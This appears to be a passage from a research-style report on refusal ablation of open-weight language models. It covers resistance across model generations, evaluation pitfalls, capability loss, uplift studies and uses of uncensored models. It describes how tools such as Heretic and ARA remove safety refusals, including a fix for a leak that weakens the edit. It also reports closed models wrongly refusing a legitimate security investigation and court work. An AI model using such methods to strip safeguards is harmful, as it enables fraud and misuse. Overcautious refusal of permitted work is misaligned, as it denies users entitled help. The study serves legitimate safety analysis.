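| Mistral-Small-2409 | 55.7 | 32.8 | 6.9 | 3.7 | 4.9 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 73.6 | 28.5 | 4.0 | 7.2 | 4.2 |
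| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1 | 20.6 | 13.8 | 12.2 | 4.7 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 88.5 | 54.6 | 18.0 | 21.9 | 18.9 |

None of the four larger pairs matched Young's prediction that the newer model in each pair would keep more refusals under every method. Averaged over the methods that delete directions, the newer model's refusal rate ranged from 1 point lower (Mistral) to 37 points higher (OLMo) than the older model's. Under ARA, it ranged from 26 points lower (Gemma) to 34 points higher (Qwen). Young therefore concluded that removal has not become uniformly harder.

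An attacker can try more than one method, so the lowest figure in each row also matters. By that measure, the most resistant model in the table is Gemma-2-27B, from June 2024, which still refused 26.6% after its most effective edit. Its successor refused 0.6%. The newer Qwen and OLMo models refused more than their predecessors, but none of the five newer models refused more than 18%. On a data-centre graphics card, a search took a median of 18 minutes for the direction-based methods and 81 minutes for ARA, so trying all four on a large model takes a little over two hours.

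### How much of the difference is real?

Some newer models refused more than older ones even before editing. The unedited Qwen3.8-27B refused 13 points more than Qwen2.5-32B, close to the 11-point gap that remained after the direction-based edits. In the Mistral pair, an 18-point gap between the originals almost disappeared after editing. OLMo is the exception, because its two originals refused nearly equally often, but deleting a direction left the newer one with far more of its refusals.

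The choice of requests can also reverse a comparison between models. Young had compiled 200 of the 972 requests from collections of requests for malicious code, and the rest came from four public test sets. After the direction-based edits, the newer Gemma's refusal rate was 49 points higher than the older one's on the code requests, but 7 points lower on the public sets.

The search also involves chance, because it starts from 30 random attempts. When Young repeated all ten searches on the small pair with a different random seed, the share of refusals changed by a median of 9.4 percentage points, and in one case by 25.2. After ARA, the newer small Qwen refused 14 points more than the older one in the first run, but there was no difference in the repeat.

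From these repeats Young estimated that one search result varies with a standard deviation of about 9.2 points. The difference between two independent results then has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{9.2^2 + 9.2^2} \approx 13$$

points, so a gap of less than about 26 points between an old and a new model could easily be luck. Only 5 of the 16 comparisons in the larger pairs exceed that. If results vary less when nearly all or nearly none of the requests meet a refusal, which is also plausible, only one survives: the 61-point increase for the projected edit on OLMo.

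Young ran each search on the larger models only once, so this estimate relies on the variability of much smaller models. The ARA results for both Qwen and Gemma are also less reliable because they come from refitted copies. To publish an ARA model, Heretic fits the correction again from the stored settings, and when it did so on a different graphics card, the number of refusals on the 100 requests used in the search changed by 5 to 9.

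No person checked WildGuard's labels either. WildGuard and OLMo come from the same developer, and OLMo's training data includes prompts from the collection used to train WildGuard, but a second judge from another company found nearly the same increase for OLMo (32 points, compared with WildGuard's 37). All the models ran with reasoning mode off and a 512-token limit on their answers, so the results may not apply to models that reason before answering.

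Given these limits, Weidmann's claim has good support from one pair, weaker support from Gemma, and none from Qwen or Mistral. This evidence is enough to reject the idea that newer models generally resist the edit, but not to say which developer's training resists it best.

The table probably also understates what hobbyists can achieve. Young tested eight abliterated copies published by other people, and four of them refused less than Young's best edit of the same model. One copy of Qwen3.8-27B refused 1.4% of the requests, compared with 14.0% for Young's best edit, and one of Olmo-3.1-32B refused 0.7%, compared with 10.8%. Their average scores on tests of ability stayed within a point of the originals. They differed more from the original models than Young's rule for Heretic allowed, or were made with a better method, so the refusals that remain in the table are partly due to Young's cautious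 search.

### An edit that did nothing

Plain deletion failed on Gemma-4-31B, which refused 89.3% of requests before the edit and 90.1% after. In every attempt with a KL divergence below 3, thirty times the limit, the model still refused at least 98 in 100 of the requests used in the search. Young couldn't establish why plain deletion failed, although ARA removed nearly all refusals from the same model.

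The difficulty with Gemma and OLMo arises partly because they multiply each number in a layer's output by its own learned factor before adding the output to the residual stream. The proof that editing the weights is the same as deleting the direction assumes that the output is added unchanged. Suppose the refusal direction is (0.6, 0.8) and an edited matrix produces (4, −3). The component along the direction is 0.6 × 4 − 0.8 × 3 = 0. If the learned factors are 1 and 2, the stream receives (4, −6), whose component along the direction is 0.6 × 4 − 0.8 × 6 = −2.4, so the edit no longer fully removes the direction.

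When Young corrected the projected edit for this leak, refusals fell by 3 to 20 points on all four Gemma and OLMo models. But the newer OLMo's refusal rate was still 57 points higher than the older one's, so the leak doesn't explain why the edit worked less well on the newer model. A developer who adopted this design for unrelated reasons accidentally weakened one version of the edit, but anyone who knows about the leak can compensate for it, with a drawback described below.

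### What a refusal count misses

Heretic counts an answer as a refusal if any of 33 markers appears in its first 100 tokens. Young (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods*, used a similar list that included "sorry", "illegal" and "unethical", and called the resulting rates coarse proxies. Such a list misses evasive answers, and it also counts a model as refusing when it gives full instructions but mentions that they are illegal.

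Young expected the phrase count to miss refusals, as it had in an earlier comparison by a Heretic contributor. Over the 42 edited models in the main analysis, its average differed from WildGuard's by only half a point. But on individual models the two differed by an average of 7 points, with the phrase count sometimes higher and sometimes lower. If the count is 7 points too high for one model and 7 too low for another, the errors cancel in the average, but a comparison of the two models is off by 14 points.

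The result also depends on how much of each answer the program searches. When it searched whole answers instead of the first 100 tokens, the phrase count gave a refusal rate 8.4 points above WildGuard's, mainly because long answers that WildGuard classified as compliant contained warnings and disclaimers further down. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the two methods agreed at 0.73 on unedited models but only at 0.40 on the larger edited ones, so the phrase count is less reliable on the models people use it to assess.

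Makers' claims based on such counts deserve some suspicion. One model card reports no refusals in 100 requests for an ARA edit of Qwen3.8-27B made with Heretic's default settings. Young's two searches with the same defaults ended with 59 and 63 refusals. The maker may have had a lucky run, or the procedures may differ in a way that neither side has found.

Even a more accurate refusal classifier leaves open what counts as a successful edit. Among the larger edited models' answers that WildGuard classified as non-refusals, a classifier built for the HarmBench test labelled 75% harmful, while WildGuard labelled 56% harmful. The rest include evasive, incomplete and harmless answers. A model that still refuses 5% of requests may not give harmful answers to all of the other 95%, and the harmful answers it does give may be incorrect.

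Judges can also mistake failure for refusal. In Abliterlitics' unreviewed comparison *Gemma 4 12B Unified*, a practitioner gave 400 HarmBench requests to the original model and 12 edited versions. The language model that judged the answers counted those that never produced the requested content as refusals. The original complied with 56% of requests to reproduce copyrighted text, while six of the ten fully abliterated versions complied with fewer, one with only 24%. Those six probably tried to recall the text and failed, or got stuck before answering, since removing refusals is unlikely to have made them more protective of copyright.

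### What KL divergence misses

In newer results from 56 edited models, Young found no correlation (−0.03) between first-token KL divergence and the change in ability. These results don't support using a divergence below 0.1 as a sign of excellent preservation, as Young did in 2025.

The most striking case is Gemma-4-31B, which lost 53 points on HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, after the corrected edit. Its average over five ability tests fell by 21 points, even though its first-token divergence was 0.06, well within the limit. OLMo-2-32B lost 8 points on average after the same correction, and its divergence was also within the limit.

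To detect damage later in the answer, one can take a complete answer from the original model and ask how probable each of its tokens is under the edited one. For an answer of $T$ tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, the divergence is

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[\ln p_{\text{orig}}(y_t) - \ln p_{\text{edit}}(y_t)\right]$$

where each probability takes the earlier tokens of the answer as given. This is the increase in loss that Arditi and colleagues measured in 2024.

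Suppose the original model gives the two words of an answer probabilities of 0.8 and 0.9. The edited model gives them 0.8 and 0.3, and its other probabilities for the first word are unchanged. The first-token KL divergence is 0, a perfect score, but the divergence averaged over the whole answer is (0 + ln 3)/2, or about 0.55, because the second word is now a third as likely.

This longer measure did track the loss of ability in Young's data, but only moderately, with a correlation of −0.48, and it is still a poor guide to tasks that don't resemble the answers used to compute it. A very large first-token value remains a useful warning. But a small one is weak evidence that an edit did little damage, and a search that minimises the first-token value may not preserve a model's programming ability.

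### What the edited models lose

Most of the edits in Young's main comparison did little damage on ordinary tests. The average change over five tests ranged from a loss of 4.2 points to a gain of 0.9. For each of the larger new models, the table shows the edit that left the fewest refusals and the change in each score, in points:

| Model and edit | Refusals left | MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | GSM8K (arithmetic) | IFEval (following instructions) | HumanEval (programs) | MBPP (programs) |
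|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, projected | 14.0% | 0.0 | +0.8 | +1.8 | −0.6 | −0.4 |
| Gemma-4-31B, ARA | 0.6% | −0.4 | +0.4 | 0.0 | −6.7 | −4.2 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B, ARA | 10.8% | −1.2 | −0.6 | +0.4 | +4.9 | −1.4 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2, projected | 4.0% | +0.1 | +0.4 | −1.1 | +2.4 | −1.0 |

HumanEval has only 164 problems, so Gemma's loss of 6.7 points amounts to 11 problems and OLMo's gain of 4.9 points to 8. Changes of one or two points on any of these tests are within the noise. The largest losses elsewhere in the study were also in programming, such as 13.2 points on MBPP for OLMo-2-32B after ARA, which suggests that programming ability is more easily damaged than exam knowledge.

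Earlier results suggested that arithmetic was the skill most easily damaged. In Young's 2025 comparison of four tools on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, changes in GSM8K scores ranged from a gain of 1.5 points to a loss of 18.8, depending on the tool and the model. In the main 2026 comparison, the largest loss on that test was 4.0 points. The tools may have improved, but the smaller loss could also be because the later study used mostly larger models and a strict limit on divergence.

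The edit still lowers scores most consistently on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. All 13 models lost points on it in 2024, but Young's five tests in 2026 did not include it. Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts*, edited a model to see whether it would serve courts better. Its TruthfulQA score fell by 7.1 points, while its scores on three tests of knowledge, common sense and instruction following changed by at most one point. In June 2026 a user tested huihui-ai's copy of Qwen3.5-27B, which had about 216,000 downloads, and found that it had lost 0.7 points on MMLU and 6.9 on TruthfulQA.

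The court study also shows why someone might accept the loss. After the edit, the model refused none of the safe prompts in *XSTest*, and its case summaries sometimes kept important details of an offence that the unedited model had left out. The share of harmful HarmBench requests it complied with rose from 14.5% to 55.5%, so a good part of the real safeguard remained. False refusals may be easier to remove than refusals of harmful requests. In Young's study, too, refusals of harmless requests fell clearly in 41 of the 42 edited models, and the exception was the failed edit of Gemma.

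### Twelve versions of one model

The Abliterlitics comparison shows how much the results depend on who makes the edit. It covers 12 edited versions of Gemma 4 12B, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and all were given the same tests. This table gives the original model's scores and the changes in points for four of the versions. GPQA is a set of difficult science questions.

| Version | Harmful requests complied with | MMLU-Pro | GPQA | TruthfulQA | Arithmetic answers never finished |
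|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 21.0% | 50.0% | 38.9% | 62.2% | 7.6% |
| Most compliant, by huihui-ai | 89.8% | −5.6 | −8.1 | −14.3 | 24.0% |
| Second most compliant | 85.8% | −2.0 | −0.5 | −4.6 | 8.6% |
| Made with OBLITERATUS | 60.8% | −10.8 | −1.5 | −7.3 | 21.2% |
| Most damaged | 67.0% | −22.4 | −6.1 | −17.2 | 38.2% |

The most compliant version was four points more compliant than the one in the row below it, but much more damaged. Across the versions, more damage did not mean more compliance. The maker of the most damaged version used an undisclosed method intended for larger models and described this version as a test. Every version lost points on TruthfulQA, including two made by a light form of fine-tuning.

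The last column counts arithmetic problems on which the model reasoned in circles until it ran out of tokens. The version by huihui-ai did this on 24% of the problems, about three times as often as the original. It scored 66.9% on GSM8K overall, compared with 82.0% for the original, but among the problems each model finished, it got 88.0% right and the original got 88.7%. The practitioner concludes that its arithmetic is intact and only its reasoning has become unstable.

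That is probably too generous. A model is more likely to get stuck on hard problems, so a version that abandons more of them is scored on an easier set, and an equal score may hide a loss of ability. The distinction hardly matters to users anyway, because failing to finish a quarter of the problems also makes a model worse at arithmetic.

The practitioner also tested a Reddit complaint that abliterated models become socially inept. The more heavily damaged versions lost about four to five times as much on academic tests as on tests of everyday reasoning, which doesn't fit the complaint. However, one otherwise sound version lost 17 points on recognising sarcasm. A few odd results are to be expected across a dozen versions and 13 tests, but the drop would still affect anyone using that version.

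### Decisions that have nothing to do with refusal

Ability tests measure whether an edited model can still find the right answer, but not whether it has become bolder or more trusting when no answer is clearly right. In *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, Fafuła (2026) looked for such changes using a task that gave the models nothing to refuse.

A Gemma model, a Qwen model and huihui-ai's edited copies of both each played the research director of a fund. For each of 60 companies on the Warsaw Stock Exchange, in each of 18 weeks, every model read the same analysts' notes and debate, then predicted whether the share price would rise or fall. Each model made every prediction five times, for a total of 5,400 predictions per model. The original models never refused. Weekly share prices are nearly unpredictable, so a consistent difference between an original and its copy reflects a leaning toward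 one answer more than skill.

The edited models were more optimistic. The Gemma copy predicted a rise 12.2 percentage points more often than its original, and the Qwen copy 7.4 points more often. The market rose over most of the period, but both models in each pair read the same material, and the difference also appeared in weeks when the market fell (9.0 points for Gemma and 10.3 for Qwen). Neither copy was better than its original at picking shares.

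Each model also had to state its confidence between 0 and 1 and write one sentence arguing against its own decision. In that sentence, both edited copies used fewer words expressing doubt and more concessions such as "although". Stated confidence fell by 0.008 in the Gemma copy and rose by 0.109 in the Qwen copy. If the edit simply made models less inhibited, both should have become more confident.

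Gemma's average confidence barely changed, though the share of its decisions with a confidence of 0.60 or less rose from 16% to 30%. The safer conclusion is that Qwen's confidence rose a lot and Gemma's didn't. This still shows that the same maker's edit can affect two models differently, and that nobody could have predicted the effect on one from the effect on the other.

Fafuła is an independent researcher, and the paper is a draft that covers one task in one language with edits by one maker. Only the increase in optimism confirmed a prediction Fafuła had registered in advance. The threshold chosen beforehand for low confidence was useless because almost no decisions fell below it, and Fafuła finalized the list of doubt words only after collecting the data. The study also didn't test another edit of similar size, such as deleting a random direction, so it is hard to tell whether the optimism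 comes from removing refusal or from disturbing the weights at all. Among the highly compliant versions of Gemma 4 12B, this maker's lost the most on TruthfulQA, so a gentler edit might shift decisions less.

An edited copy can also differ from its original in its chat template, the file that wraps messages in markers. The edited Gemma in the study came with an outdated template that garbled the instructions. Fafuła noticed this only after comparing the exact text that reached each model, then discarded the edited Gemma's results and ran the model again. A home user would have blamed the edit for the problem or not noticed it.

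### How surgical is it?

The size of an edit is a poor guide to its effects. The most compliant version of Gemma 4 12B changed only 12 of the model's weight matrices, fewer than most of its rivals did, but it still lost 14 points on TruthfulQA.

The claim that the edit removes refusals and leaves everything else alone holds up fairly well for exam questions and arithmetic, if the maker was careful. It doesn't hold for TruthfulQA, where every model discussed here with published before-and-after scores did worse after the edit, and Fafuła's results make it doubtful for judgement under uncertainty. Someone choosing between two abliterated copies would need to know about these losses, but the tools optimise a phrase count and a first-token divergence, which don't measure them.

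## What can a model do once it stops refusing?

Someone who wants help with a crime needs more than a model that agrees to help. Compliance is agreeing to a request, and competence is giving an answer that works. The chance that a request produces a working answer is the product of the two:

$$P(\text{working answer}) = P(\text{complies}) \times P(\text{answer works, if it complies})$$

Suppose a model refuses 90 of 100 requests and half of its answers to the other 10 work, so it gives 5 working answers. If refusal ablation removes every refusal and the new answers work as often as the old ones, the model gives 50 working answers. Removing refusals can't increase that number further.

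The edit raises only the first factor because it gives the model no new knowledge. The requests used to find the refusal direction come without answers, so the model can't learn chemistry or programming from them. Consistent with this, Epifantsev and colleagues found that deleting the refusal direction barely changed a model's choices on a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge.

A model that stops refusing can do only what it was already capable of, which may be more than it has shown. If a model refuses every request of a certain kind, users can't tell from its responses whether it is able to answer them.

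### Code models that agreed and failed

In *Willing but Unable*, Carleo, Liguori and colleagues (2026) measured compliance and competence separately. They wanted programs with known security flaws, which help train software to detect such flaws, but models often refuse to write them. In their experiment, a model received a safe Python program and had to rewrite it with an SQL injection flaw, a common mistake that lets an attacker pass commands to a database through an ordinary input field.

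The group used 20 fairly long web applications and 50 short snippets, with three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight family built for programming. They edited each model with OBLITERATUS, then ran the original and edited versions three times on all 70 programs, for 1,260 answers in total. Three automatic detectors checked the programs, and two of the researchers read every one that a detector had flagged. The table gives the percentage of requests that each model refused and the percentage that produced the flaw:

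| Model and programs | Refused before edit | Flaw produced before edit | Flaw produced after edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, long | 0.0 | 31.7 | 25.0 |
| 3B, short | 6.7 | 50.0 | 48.0 |
| 7B, long | 73.3 | 21.7 | 90.0 |
| 7B, short | 4.7 | 94.0 | 89.3 |
| 14B, long | 100.0 | 0.0 | 88.3 |
| 14B, short | 100.0 | 0.0 | 96.7 |

Refusal was the only real obstacle for the largest model, which had seemed incapable of the task before the edit. The smallest model rarely refused even before the edit, so it failed about as often afterwards. Sometimes it copied the safe program and added a comment, and sometimes it changed the wrong part.

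The 7B model's results on long programs provide a check on the product formula. The original model answered 16 of 60 requests, and 13 of those answers (81%) contained the flaw. If it was equally able to produce the flaw for the requests it refused, removing refusals should have produced the flaw in about 81% of all cases. The actual figure was 90%, which is close enough given that the prediction is based on 16 answers.

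Carleo and colleagues conclude that success after the edit depends on a model's size. Their evidence is mostly the gap between the 3B and 7B models, because the 14B model did no better than the 7B on long programs and only 7 points better on short ones. The task may be too easy to separate the two larger models. The study also covers only one model family and one type of flaw, and planting a flaw in a program one already has is much easier than breaking into someone else's system. But the group ran every model on a laptop without a dedicated graphics card, so home hardware is enough for a task this easy.

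### More unsafe answers, hardly better ones

David and Gervais (2026), in *Ablating Safety*, asked whether removing refusals makes models more useful for legitimate security work. They gave three Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, 30 defensive tasks such as repairing vulnerable code, 20 general tasks and 10 requests for misuse. They deleted the refusal direction while the models ran, without editing the weights. For comparison, they also deleted a random direction and fine-tuned the models on 240 examples of security work. Security scores run from 0 to 1:

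| Version | Security score | Security tasks refused | Unsafe compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.46 | 17% | 10% |
| Random direction deleted | 0.47 | 11% | 10% |
| Refusal direction deleted | 0.50 | 11% | 47% |
| Fine-tuned on security tasks | 0.87 | 0% | 13% |

The original models refused only 17% of the security tasks, so refusals can't have been the main reason for their low scores. If a refused task scores zero, their overall score of 0.46 means they averaged 0.46 / 0.83, or about 0.55, on the tasks they attempted. At that average, cutting refusals to 11% should raise the overall score to 0.89 × 0.55, or about 0.49, which is close to the actual score.

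Even that small gain is uncertain. Deleting a random direction reduced refusals just as much, and in a pilot with fewer prompts, deleting the refusal direction lowered all three models' security scores by 0.08 to 0.12. The results do rule out a large improvement in these models.

The rise in unsafe compliance is clearer, although it is only from about 3 to 14 answers out of 30. It didn't happen with the random direction, so it isn't a general effect of disturbing the model. However, the scoring counts an answer as unsafe if it doesn't refuse and uses procedural language, whether or not the procedure would work. Young's much larger test has a similar limitation. Many of the answers classified as harmful may have been incomplete, because 65.8% of the edited models' non-refusals reached the length limit.

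Fine-tuning did much better than ablation on the security tasks, though part of the improvement may come from the model learning what the scoring rules reward. In a stricter test that ran the repaired code, the fine-tuned model passed two of four tasks, while the original and the version without the refusal direction each passed one. Still, training can go beyond the limit on ablation by adding competence. A person with good examples and the skill to train on them could remove an open-weight model's refusals and then teach it the subject.

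Ablation may at least bring a model closer to the limit of its abilities than a jailbreak (a prompt written to get past refusals) does. *The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measures how much accuracy a model loses when a jailbreak succeeds, and Young cites losses of up to 92% in models trained to refuse harmless subjects. Models whose weights are edited carefully usually lose a few points on ordinary tests.

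### The limit rises with each release

Ablation adds no knowledge to a model, but developers keep releasing models with more knowledge. How much users gain from ablation therefore depends on how far open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into a single index of capability. It reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap on the index was 8 points, similar to the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier Epoch AI comparison found a lag of three months and 7 points.

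The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the computer security capabilities of two leading Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) puts them 4 to 7 months behind closed models, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported a lag of 6 to 7 months for the newer GLM-5.3 on a separate index of cyber capability.

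These estimates could all be too low. A forum analysis, *How far behind are open models*, compared public tests with private ones, which developers can't easily train for, and found that the public tests underestimate the gap by almost a factor of two. Epoch AI's estimate of four months might then be closer to eight.

For the long-run trend, the difference between four and eight months matters less than it seems. If open-weight models are $L$ months behind, their capability at time $t$ is

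$$C_{\text{open}}(t) = C_{\text{closed}}(t - L)$$

As long as $L$ stays the same, open-weight models improve as fast as closed ones, but later. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best models could do apprentice-level security tasks in 2023, and in 2025 they began to complete tasks that usually need ten years' experience. With a lag of less than a year, open-weight models should begin to complete such tasks by 2026. Removing a model's refusals still takes minutes or hours, so each year the same edit gives users access to more capabilities.

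Sometimes a model already complies, so there are no refusals to remove. AISI and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on turning known flaws in the Chrome browser into working attacks. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the unedited model helped with offensive tasks without objecting. It did better than GLM-5.2 but much worse than the leading American models, and it failed at the hardest levels. It was limited by its ability, which ablation wouldn't have improved.

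The lag also gives defenders time. Security researchers told NPR, in an article republished by WXXI News, that companies using closed models to find and fix their own security flaws may stay ahead of attackers who use open-weight ones. AISI warns in The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* that a shorter lag leaves less time for this.

These comparisons cover the best open-weight models, most of which are too large for a home computer. The most common uncensored models have about 8 billion parameters, so a typical hobbyist's model is less capable. But small models are improving too, and anyone can use a large one through a hosted service.

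### A laboratory trial with novices

A user who gets a working answer for a physical task still has to carry out the task. Researchers call the difference between what people achieve with a model and without one "uplift". The best evidence on uplift in biology is a randomised trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

The participants were 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Their tasks modelled the process of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a stand-in virus that carried a fluorescent protein. They received goals but no protocols, and had to choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. A random 77 of them could use the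 internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 could use only the internet, with language models blocked.

Four of the 77 people with models completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). That difference is far too small to support a conclusion. More of the people with models succeeded at growing cells (68.8% compared with 55.3%), but this could also be due to chance (P = 0.059).

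Hong and colleagues also divided the work into 22 smaller steps, and for 21 of them the completion rate was higher among people with models than among those without. In a statistical analysis added after seeing the results, the researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that access to language models multiplies success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6.

The participants' records suggest why the benefit was small. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but often got DNA sequences and reagents wrong in the cloning task. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because manual techniques are easier to learn by watching someone. AISI, by contrast, finds that models outperform experts with doctorates at writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments. Both findings can be true, since an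 expert can spot a wrong reagent that a novice may miss.

Hong and colleagues ran their trial with the models' safety classifiers switched off, but this doesn't remove trained refusals, so the models may still have declined some requests. Any refusals probably made little difference, because participants were asking about ordinary laboratory techniques. But the trial didn't compare a model that refuses with one that doesn't, so it can't show what ablation adds.

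The study is also weak evidence about models from 2026. The participants mostly used Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5, and OpenAI models such as o3. GPT-5 became available with less than a third of the sessions left. If open-weight models are less than a year behind closed ones, the best of them had caught up with most of the models the participants used by the summer of 2026, and someone using an edited copy today may get better help than the participants did.

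Even for the models it tested, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. So few people succeeded in either group that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The researchers warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case, which would involve more skilled users or models connected to specialised tools. But they also supplied the laboratory and materials and simplified some tasks, so completing the core tasks doesn't mean that someone could carry out the whole process alone.

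### When agreement is most of the harm

Refusal is the main obstacle to many harmful requests, because they require little skill from the model or the user. Almost any chat model can write an abusive message or a script for a fraudulent phone call, and the user only has to send it or read it aloud.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an edit raises a model's compliance from 5% to 95% on requests for both fraud scripts and laboratory procedures. Of the fraud scripts it writes, 90% are good enough, and every user can use them. Of the laboratory procedures, 10% are correct, and 5% of users could carry out a correct one.

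| Request | Leads to success before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud script | 4.5% | 85.5% |
| Laboratory procedure | 0.025% | 0.475% |

Both success rates rise nineteenfold, but the edit adds 81 successful scripts per 100 requests and fewer than one successful procedure per 200. The model's limited competence therefore offers much more protection against difficult crimes than against easy ones. The difficult case is no less important, because one success with a dangerous virus could do more harm than a great many fraudulent calls.

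An abliterated model's encouragement could push an isolated user towards violence even if its instructions were useless. Samuel Hunter, a senior scientist at NCITE, told NPR that he worries less about the information these models provide than about how they "egg users on". He described a cheerful model praising the idea of building a bomb, and imagined the effect on someone with no other social contact.

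Damage from the edit may also increase the risk of this kind of harm. Edited models lose points on TruthfulQA, where a good answer often has to correct a false belief, and the two that Fafuła tested became more optimistic. Both changes make a model less useful for research, but in a conversation with someone who has a grievance and a plan, they might make it more likely to accept the grievance and expect the plan to succeed. Nobody in these studies tested that, and Hunter's account is an impression from demonstrations, so the size of the effect is unknown.

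The harm that ablation adds also depends on what people could do without it. A fraudster can copy an old script, and users can sometimes get past an ordinary chatbot's refusals by rewording a request, for example as a poem. An abliterated model saves them that effort and can write a new script for every victim, which probably matters more to someone running a large fraud than to someone who needs a single script.

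## Who uses these models, and what harm has been seen?

Someone who runs an abliterated model at home leaves no record with any company, so nobody knows how many people use these models or what they ask. Indirect evidence suggests that erotic fiction and role-play are the most common specific uses. Some businesses and criminals sell services built on uncensored models, but the best-known services don't use abliterated ones. As of October 2026, none of the cases described below ties an abliterated model to a completed attack.

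### Why the evidence is thin

Download counts and makers' descriptions don't show who uses a model or for what. Downloads are also hard to trace. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* reports that people can often download an altered model without logging in, even when the original's developer requires an account. On forums, people say what they did or want to do, but some of them are boasting. A survey could reach lawful users, but the two large studies of uncensored models relied on files and descriptions and didn't question anyone.

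Court cases give the most reliable evidence, but Hadley (2026), in *Guardrails Under Test*, calls arrests and prosecutions a lagging indicator because they reflect conduct from months or years earlier and include only cases that led to a charge. Adam Hadley directs Tech Against Terrorism, a British non-profit that works to disrupt terrorist activity online.

The evidence is also skewed, because known cases would mostly involve commercial chatbots even if criminals used local models just as often. When someone plans a crime with ChatGPT, OpenAI may have a copy of the conversation, and the police can ask for it. A conversation with a local model exists only on the user's computer. Police need some other reason to seize the computer, but if they do seize it, they may find the model, a file of several gigabytes, and any conversations the software saved. NCITE therefore goes too far in describing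 such conversations as untraceable by anyone, including law enforcement.

### Fiction, needless refusals and security work

Lawful uses are easier to study because the people who make and use models for them have less to hide. Lin and colleagues searched the tags and descriptions of their 11,598 uncensored models for words that indicate a purpose, and found at least one for 97% of them. A model can appear in several rows:

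| Purpose in the tags or description | Models |
|---|---|
| General uncensored answers | 5,056 |
| Adult role-play | 3,446 |
| Sexual content | 2,411 |
| Adult storytelling | 2,369 |
| Violent content | 832 |
| Unrestricted coding | 807 |
| Offensive computer security | 413 |
| Medical advice and anatomy | 390 |
| Hateful or insulting speech | 238 |
| Self-harm and mental health | 237 |

Sex and fiction are far more common than the other specific purposes in the table, which covers uncensored models of every kind. There is less evidence about abliterated models alone. An NPR article republished by WXXI News mentions several X accounts whose owners said they had used abliterated models to generate pornography.

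Program code is better evidence than a description because it shows what someone built. Lin and colleagues found 229 applications on GitHub that use uncensored models. Most run on the user's own machine and have benign purposes, such as processing documents or acting as a voice assistant. The researchers classed 14 as malicious, all for adult role-play or storytelling, including one that imitates Hitler.

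Uncensored models can be useful for processing documents because other models sometimes refuse ordinary work by mistake, as with the court summaries in an earlier section. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face gives another example in CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, Hugging Face tried to investigate with advanced closed models, which refused because they misidentified the investigation as an attack. It used Chinese open-weight models instead. Jernite doesn't say that anyone had altered them, so the example supports the need for models that refuse less, but an unedited model can sometimes meet that need.

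Most of the evidence that people use these models for security work comes from statements by people in the field. Schwartz told NPR that models without guardrails help catch criminals and do security research, and Samuel Hunter of NCITE said that police may use them to simulate terrorist attacks. The company WhiteRabbitNeo has also published several models for offensive security and sells access to them through a website.

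Research is the best-documented use because researchers publish what they do. Carleo and colleagues needed edited models to write flawed programs, and Young needed them to study refusal. But researchers probably account for very few of the millions of downloads.

### Services built on uncensored models

Websites that offer AI companions or hacking assistants rarely name the model they use. To identify the models, Lin and colleagues started with 853 web applications that advertised uncensored services and narrowed them to 188 that appeared to generate text. They then looked for model names in the applications' settings pages, in users' discussions and in the data each site exchanged with the browser.

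Researchers identified the models behind 65 of the 188 applications, and 52 of those 65 used at least one uncensored open-weight model. For 58% of the 52, the evidence came from network traffic, which is more reliable than a user's guess on a forum. The models behind the other 123 applications remain unknown, so 52 is a minimum.

Of the 52 services, 37 offer erotic role-play, 15 uncensored chat, 10 help with hacking or malicious code, and 8 erotic storytelling. Some offer more than one. The study is about cybercrime and counts 43 services as malicious, including those for erotic role-play and storytelling. Most readers would call far fewer of them criminal. Security professionals can lawfully use even one of the 10 hacking services, WhiteRabbitNeo's. Breach of licence is a more widespread offence, since 25 of the 52 services make money from models whose licences restrict commercial use.

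Muah.AI, an erotic role-play service with over 14,000 active users, hid where its models came from. It called two of them "LLMv1 (NSFW)" and "LLMv2 (NSFW)", but users' discussions showed that they were Dolphin models, which anyone can download. Membership costs $19.99 to $99.99 a month, and Lin and colleagues found 183 accounts that reported paying.

They also cite a news report, based on data hacked from Muah.AI, that said some prompts described child sexual abuse. Muah.AI forbids such prompts and has begun to remove them, though some users have tried to get around the rules. The hacked data are rare direct evidence of what people ask an uncensored service, but they don't show which model answered, because Muah.AI offers more than one, including closed models such as GPT-4.

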